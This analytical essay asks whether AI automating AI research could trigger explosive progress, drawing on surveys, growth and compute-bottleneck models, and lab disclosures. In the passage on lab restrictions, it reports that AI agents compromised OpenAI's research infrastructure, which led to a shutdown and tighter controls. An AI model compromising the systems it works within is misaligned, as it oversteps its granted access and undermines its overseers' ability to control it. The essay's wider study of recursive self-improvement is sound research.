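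The institute's summaries of both rounds compare experts with superforecasters and, on most questions, with the public. They don't separate lab staff from university researchers, so they provide no evidence about the gap.

In August 2025, METR surveyed experts and superforecasters about something much closer to an explosion. They saw an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If its growth rate tripled, a year's worth of growth would take four months. That is a smaller acceleration than the tenfold one Chan and colleagues work through, and these forecasters still thought it unlikely. A tripling could also come partly from more chips, so the chance that better research alone would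 cause it must be lower.

The same paper compares this with a forecast by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's figure is several times higher, but it concerns automating research rather than the acceleration that might follow, so someone could accept both figures.

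Economists have less extreme views on economic growth than the word "explosive" suggests. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, tech workers and professional forecasters who expected significant advances in AI by 2030. They thought that under the fastest scenarios, US growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be in the labour force. Even at the height of the war, the American economy grew by less than 20% a year, whereas in models of explosive economic growth the rate keeps rising. The survey's growth forecasts also assume that AI advances very fast, so they don't show how likely that is.

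### Surveys of published researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its questionnaire includes the argument for an intelligence explosion almost in full. Respondents read that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and they say how likely this argument is to be broadly correct.

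Grace and colleagues reported that in 2023, about half of those who answered gave the argument for explosive progress at least a roughly even chance of being correct. The question assumes automation, so it isolates the step that the interviews left unclear. But it concerns technology in general, not only AI capabilities, and giving an argument an even chance is a weak commitment. Still, if nearly all academic AI researchers had dismissed the idea, a survey of conference authors should have produced a much lower figure.

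The survey is better known for its forecast dates. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they will be able to replace people in every occupation. The answers are decades apart, even though the questions sound similar.

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
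| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest round, forecasts under the two wordings differed by 56 years. A gap between labs and universities would have to be very large to stand out against that difference, unless both groups had answered exactly the same question. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison that takes the lab figure from one survey and the academic figure from another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that surveys of experts may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

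AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Such a check can compare career stages or countries, but it can't show whether sceptics were more likely to ignore the invitation.

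A much smaller poll asked about self-improvement directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online in October 2026. About 26% thought that AI systems that can help build better versions of themselves with little human involvement already existed. Another 21% expected them within two years, and only 3% said they would never come. Yet 52% thought that human-level AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, the view that separated many of the interviewed academics from most of the lab researchers. A researcher can apparently believe both that AI already improves itself and that current methods will not be enough. With 103 volunteers, these percentages could easily be off by ten points, and Playtech gives no breakdown by employer.

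How much concern a survey finds also depends on whether it prompts respondents. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any worry, and only 3% put existential risk first. The interviewees answered a different question, but the contrast supports the suspicion that their high concern is unusual in the field.

Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey does not give separate results for industry and universities. It reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. If lab researchers expect faster progress, their shrinking share of the sample should have pushed the forecast dates later. Instead, the date for machines that can do every task moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, so researchers outside the frontier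 labs probably shortened their forecasts.

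## Which technical questions lie under the disagreement?

Economists and AI researchers have written equations for much the same argument that AI Impacts put to its respondents. These make it easier to see what people would have to disagree about, starting with whether a growing automated workforce would more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new improvements.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues borrow a formula from the economics of innovation:

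dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour, from people or machines. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the added workers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

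Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. In the simplest case, a company halves the computing power needed to run an automated researcher, so it can run twice as many on the same chips. Other improvements make each system more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but they admit that this is questionable.

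If E is a multiple of A, the percentage growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, progress accelerates because every improvement makes the next one come faster. Progress continues at a steady percentage rate when r equals 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

Small changes in the exponents β and λ can greatly change how fast software improves. Suppose software quality doubles nine times, making it 512 times better, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software progress now takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

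| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | About two weeks | About 17 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same | 4.5 months | About 40 months |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 23% longer | About two years | About 107 months |

Chan and colleagues calculated the first row from estimates of past progress in AI research, and the other two come from the same arithmetic with less favourable exponents. All three rows assume that AI has fully automated the research, but the same improvement takes less than a year and a half in one row and almost nine years in another. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of automated researchers join the work.

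The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual version of the model, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. Halving both exponents in the first row would leave r unchanged, but the pace of progress would then take about 32 months to increase tenfold. Software would have to become about 130,000 times better in that time, instead of about 360 times. AI might reach the limits of possible improvement before then.

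Ord, who works at Oxford University, also points out that if A measures efficiency, the explosion in the model is in the quantity of research labour, not in intelligence. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

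The estimates may be too high because they cover years when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the progress that looks like better software came from more chips, or would have been impossible without them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. An explosion driven by software alone would happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so such improvements would help less. Growth in computing power may also explain the surprisingly high λ, if it made additional researchers look more productive than they were.

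The estimates may also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as further training on specific skills or better ways of using tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several less capable ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability add more to the workforce than the estimates reflect.

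Other problems could push r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which distorts the result if their numbers grew at a different rate. The estimates also use the efficiency of training AI models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the efficiency of running them. Finally, economists have checked this kind of growth model against rates of a few per cent a year. An explosion would involve growth many times faster, with far more researchers than any field has ever had.

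Someone who thinks r is 0.7 and someone who thinks it is 1.4 can therefore both cite the same study. Explosive progress also requires r to stay above 1 for many doublings, and Chan and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually as AI approaches physical limits.

### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, and several of the researchers Forethought interviewed said it was the main limit on how much they could achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how readily a company can replace one input with the other.

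When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example when researchers choose their tests better or run smaller ones. Whether an explosion follows then depends on r, as in Chan and colleagues' model. When σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort, and acceleration could continue without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

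Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have greatly increased their computing power per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

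They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on which assumption is used.

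The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company spent on research, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, attributes only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The two estimates may use different definitions of research, and the exact ratio matters little if it stayed constant. But if it changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong. The more optimistic version is also uncertain, because its σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently.

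A σ below 1 could still allow a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, which is more than enough to compress years into months. If σ is 0.5, and labour and computing power have equal weight at the start, the same formula gives at most a doubling of speed. Sceptics therefore have to show that computing power would become a bottleneck early, and nobody has measured σ well enough to tell whether it would.

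Much depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported research from a University of Chicago group that supports the sceptics. According to Josephson, the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. If so, small experiments might miss the discoveries needed for explosive progress.

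In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that company researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale, because companies have expected more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Software progress also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. Whitfill and Wu's second model excludes this benefit because they assume that the size of the AI models worth testing grows just as fast.

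### Data

AI models have learned mainly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an automated researcher can change a training program and measure whether the model learns faster. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

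This could produce a real but narrow explosion. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not much better at most other valuable work. Ord likewise doubts that unlimited computing power would make current systems good at tasks that have no clear way to score the result. A researcher who expects this acceleration might call it an intelligence explosion, while a sceptic might accept the same forecast without calling it one.

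Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms can replace data at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If he is right, the automated workforce would mostly have to produce data. It could do some of this, for example by building new practice tasks for models, but filtering poor text out of the training data may bring only a one-time gain.

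### Judgement and the tasks that remain

Many of the interviewees expected AI to carry out experiments well before it could reliably choose good ones. The published evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, though high ratings do not show that an idea will work. They cite another that found weaknesses in both the ideas and their execution. Anthropic reports that its models have improved at choosing the next step in a research project.

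METR tested how far AI agents get when they can spend more on a research problem. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found improvements cheaply at first, but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Contributors to the project estimate that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and spending on people kept producing gains well past the point where the agents levelled off. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach.

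If this is typical, doubling the number of automated researchers adds much less than double the research labour, and the growth model's assumption about E is too generous. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on one task. It also shows what happens when a company spends more on the same AI system, whereas in the feedback loop each generation is better than the last and may find improvements that the last one could not.

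Even a small share of work that only people can do would limit the speed of research if the rest had to wait for it. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If people did only 1%, the limit would be a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which this human share shrinks by μ (mu) percent for each 1% improvement in technology. The model leaves out shortages of computing power. Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much they would slow research.

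Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, explained in a podcast why some ordinary abilities might take AI a long time. Going from an average club chess player to a world champion took AI about 100,000 times as much computing power and software progress. Erdil thinks this wide range among people shows that evolution never optimised the brain for chess. Nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, so evolution probably refined those abilities much more, and they may be harder for AI to match. He expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, down from his estimate of 40 in November 2023.

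His example of weak planning was a Claude model that took 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. AI systems have since learned to complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, so the example is out of date. The argument also applies better to the economy as a whole than to AI research. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is done at companies that know their workflows well.

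In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a different reason to doubt explosive progress. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it rarely manages today, but not intelligent enough in any one field to transform that field. Software developers would have much better tools but face largely the same constraints. Someone who expects an explosion could accept most of this, because the feedback loop can start with AI that reliably matches human researchers. Lambert's point about constraints is harder to answer, because reliable assistants would still need computing power and data.

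### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network software, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in an essay that later writers still cite. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), he argued that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and concluded that one person cannot do this in a lifetime. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet adds that human intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of it is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains.

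This objection is strong against Good's single machine that designs a better one by itself, but weaker against an automated workforce with millions of members, access to everything the field has published and a company's computers to experiment on. Chollet's point about civilisation even supports the other side, because large groups of people with shared knowledge have built AI systems that no individual could have built.

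Chollet also argued that general intelligence does not exist, partly by citing a mathematical theorem that no problem-solving method beats all others across every possible problem. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replies that an AI system only has to outperform people in this universe, and that its failure in a completely random one would be irrelevant. The theorem does not rule out systems good at a very wide range of real tasks.

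Chollet's best argument against explosive progress concerns bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he agreed that systems can improve themselves recursively but said this typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because once one part of a system improves, another part limits it. Cunningham and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed once and then has to find gains elsewhere. Rapid acceleration could end when AI has improved the parts it handles best.

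Those who expect an explosion can answer that past progress already ran into such bottlenecks, and that the central estimates of r were still above 1. But during that period companies could relieve a shortage of computing power by buying more. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while everything else stayed the same.

### The time each improvement takes

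In the growth model, progress is continuous and each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to train and test a new system before using it for research. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. In the fastest row of the table, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. Progress can be that fast only if training becomes shorter or the gains don't require a new model each time.

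Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so each generation of models could take less time to develop than the one before. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools, but it is unclear how much they can improve it before they need a new one.

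Ord studies what happens when the time needed to complete the loop, which he calls the generation time, has a minimum. In the mathematics of economic growth, r above 1 leads to infinite quality in finite time. A fixed minimum generation time prevents this, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. If the minimum were a month and each generation doubled software quality, quality could still rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

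Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would happen in stages. Progress would speed up while automation shortened the loop, then continue at a very high but steady percentage rate, and then level off as AI approached some limit. People who imagine progress accelerating toward infinity and people who expect it to remain exponential could both be describing parts of this path. Ord does not regard the slower versions as safe, since making the whole research process ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

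### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also examined whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies returns to research of 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of software efficiency would have to more than double research effort. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

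Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers had reported in a survey that they were four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is only about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but getting stronger.

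The conclusion is sensitive to the first assumption. Published estimates of yearly software progress range from about threefold to tenfold. At a tenfold rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over those 16 points is only about 4% per point. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than calculated.

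Passing the threshold would not settle the argument either. Ord shows that whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the whole path ahead, so a measurement over a short period is only limited evidence. Acceleration could begin and then stop at the next bottleneck, or a process that looks too weak today could strengthen as AI does more of the work.

### Where the models and the data come from

Most of this modelling comes from outside the frontier labs. Cunningham's co-authors include economists at Stanford, MIT, Columbia and Yale, and Whitfill and Wu were at MIT and Yale when they published their estimates of σ. Academics have therefore supplied much of the formal case for taking an explosion seriously and some of the main reasons for doubting it. Even within one institute, Erdil's and Barnett's forecasts for major economic effects of AI differed by a factor of two or three, although both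 had access to the same research and worked with the same colleagues.

Lab researchers such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed the paper by Chan and colleagues alongside professors, but the signatories did not need to agree on how likely explosive progress is. One could think it more likely than not, while another could give it a 10% chance and sign because the consequences would be so serious.

But the companies hold many of the numbers required for the models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI for research. They also lack reliable figures for how many of each company's employees are researchers, and for the computing power behind AI models released since 2024. Outsiders must fill these gaps with press reports, salary websites and surveys.

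The data are so weak that two careful, well-informed researchers can reach opposite conclusions about r or σ. This explains why individuals disagree, but not why people at frontier labs would lean one way and academics the other. If the two groups do differ in this way, the published models can't fully explain it.

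## What can lab researchers see that outsiders cannot?

Lab staff can see numbers that outside modellers have to guess, so they may expect explosive progress simply because they know more. This private evidence bears on both whether AI can take over AI research and what would happen if it did.

Lab researchers can use models before they are released, which mostly helps them judge how much of AI research can be automated. Someone who has watched an unreleased model debug a training run knows earlier than a professor what AI can do. But that experience is only weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate or run into diminishing returns once research is automated.

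Lab researchers can see the records of their company's training experiments, including the failed ones, and these records bear directly on explosive growth. Suppose a company tested 200 ideas in one year and ten of them improved its largest models, and the next year it needed 400 ideas to get ten improvements. Its researchers would know that improvements were becoming harder to find. They could also check how often small experiments had correctly predicted the results of large ones. That reliability largely determines whether computing power would limit an automated research workforce.

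Companies also know how they divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues write that better estimates of r require these figures. Finally, companies can see from logs of AI use which research tasks staff hand over to AI and how often it finishes them without help.

Staff can also see what happens when they lose access to their best model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down the service used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. From 7 August, staff could run the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to training Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but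 increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's staff could compare the speed of their research before and after these restrictions, but the published analysis covers only where the computing power went.

### How long do models stay inside?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Known cases give a rough idea of how long this stage lasts. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and adjustments before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic polled its researchers about their work with its Mythos Preview model, and the company's chart of code output marks internal access to the model separately from its release. OpenAI was training Astra-class models by 20 July 2026 and published Astra's system card, a document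 on the model's abilities and risks, in September. The gap was at least six weeks, though the training date doesn't show when researchers began using Astra for their own work.

The recent cases suggest a head start of several weeks to a few months. They probably understate it, because outsiders usually learn about internal use only when a company releases a model or decides to discuss it. They might never hear about a model that a company used for a year and then abandoned. A few outsiders sometimes get access to models that most academics can't use. Clark, for example, describes a startup, Physical Superintelligence, that used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008.

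According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, lab researchers with a six-week lead see AI complete tasks about 30% longer than outsiders do, and with a six-month lead, nearly three times as long. That gap could matter a lot when judging whether AI will automate research next year, but it can't explain much of a disagreement about whether automation is three years away or 30. Outsiders would miss far more if progress sped up, because at ten times today's pace, six weeks would contain more than a year's worth of progress at the current rate.

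Staff can also do more with a model than a customer can. Kwon and Casper note that companies often internally use versions trained to comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read the company's code and start training runs. A professor testing the released version is therefore testing a more restricted system, even if the underlying model is the same.

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, half expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competition most often, since releasing a good automated researcher would help rivals too. In ten interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers are not available for research. One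 former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

Money was also the main argument for release. A startup founder said labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires showing investors growing revenue. A doctoral student expected a compromise in which a company keeps its largest model to itself and sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Outsiders would then get better models over time but never use the company's best one.

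### What have the labs published?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work. The following month, Anthropic released an article with several previously unreported measurements.

| Anthropic's measure | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines of code, whatever they are worth |
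| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' estimates of their output with Mythos Preview | Median of four times their output without AI | A poll of 130 staff; Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judged the results, and the mix of tasks can change |
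| Speeding up code that trains a small model | From 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |
| Choosing a better next research step than a person | From 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the person had taken a detour |

The last measure comes closest to testing research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would do next, given the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models have improved at catching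 mistakes, but this is far from showing that they choose research directions better than people.

In a separate experiment, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

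Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. In its view, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI can do a growing share of that work. The measurements suggest that each researcher now gets much more done, but none of them estimates r, so they can't show whether progress would keep accelerating.

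In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL4 accounted for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype based on internal work records, including Slack messages.

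Someone still gives Claude the tasks it "leads", although the word could suggest that Claude sets the research agenda. Claude's share of the work also doesn't determine how much faster research goes. Suppose the percentages measure working time and the 26% now takes people no time. If everything else went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If the work at AL3 also took half as long, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index can't show which case is closer to the truth.

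Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work in a sample week in July. Outsiders can infer something about the company's priorities from this figure, but to estimate how explosive progress might unfold, they would need to know how computing power is split between experiments, training and running AI researchers. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements.

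On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" and published measurements of how much its research organisation uses agents. OpenAI uses the term for an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including some tasks that would take an experienced person a few days. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for less total time than its human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work is handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

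Some of OpenAI's other results support more cautious forecasts. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny fraction of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these individual measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

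People have drawn very different conclusions from such disclosures. When OpenAI released its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). After Anthropic's June article, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained in Scientific American that the big companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Giansiracusa, another sceptic in the same magazine article, expected AI to keep progressing and said that progress might or might not speed up.

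### Does faster work mean faster progress?

In the Mythos system card, Anthropic puts the overall R&D speed-up "well short of" twofold, as METR (2026) points out in a July note on the company's code output. Anthropic has not claimed that fourfold productivity means fourfold progress. A fourfold productivity gain is compatible with the smaller overall speed-up because research also depends on computing power, which researchers do not increase by working faster.

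METR gives several reasons why the amount of code may exaggerate AI's benefit even to researchers. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It may also speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Because they enjoy working with AI, researchers may also write code that contributes nothing to their research.

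Estimating overall progress from a researcher's speed-up requires knowing how much extra labour helps when computing power stays limited. Anthropic estimated that its researchers' speed-up would have to be about ten times larger than the one it observed to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40-fold and strongly disagrees. Its author guesses that fivefold would be enough, while METR's note gives a guess of about 3.5-fold.

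We can compare these guesses using Davidson's formula for compute bottlenecks if we assume that labour and computing power start with equal weight and that computing power stays fixed.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Implied σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 times | About 0.5 | About 2 times |
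| Redwood Research | About 5 times | About 0.7 | About 7 times |
| METR | About 3.5 times | About 1.5 | No maximum |

These calculations are rough, because none of the three made its estimate with this formula. But on these assumptions, Anthropic's estimate would put the company close to the sceptics who think limited computing power would prevent an explosion. If METR's guess is right, researchers who were four times as productive should already have more than doubled the pace of progress, which conflicts with the system card. So either the staff's estimate is too high or extra labour helps less than METR thinks, and better internal data could show which.

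Insiders and outsiders also measure progress differently. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on that version. Outside estimates using Epoch's version put the model on the existing trend. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and AI agent tasks, whereas Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index may be better for detecting the start of a feedback loop, because programming matters more than mathematics for AI research.

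The internal index could also exaggerate the jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may work harder to improve its models on the tests it uses internally. It also considers that Mythos may have been unusually large for its time, in which case progress might slow again with later models. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result. The article did not verify his analysis, and it notes that one older model's score in his graph did not match the public figure. An Anthropic employee who looked at the internal index in spring 2026 could therefore reasonably have seen an acceleration, while a professor who followed the public index saw none.

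### What did outsiders with access find?

Even with inside access, lab researchers sometimes have to rely on judgment rather than hard data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument, from its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees who had used the model on real research, and its conclusion depended on whether they judged the model's abilities correctly.

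METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers AI use in February and March. Chan and colleagues quote statements from two companies in it. OpenAI reported using AI in "practically all parts of the company", including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reported that AI plays some part in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. These statements are good evidence that AI use had spread widely by early spring, but they do not show how much it sped up research.

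METR's later assessment of Anthropic did estimate the speed-up, but even with internal data and 11 weeks at the company, METR could not tell a modest improvement from a threefold one.

### What can academics use?

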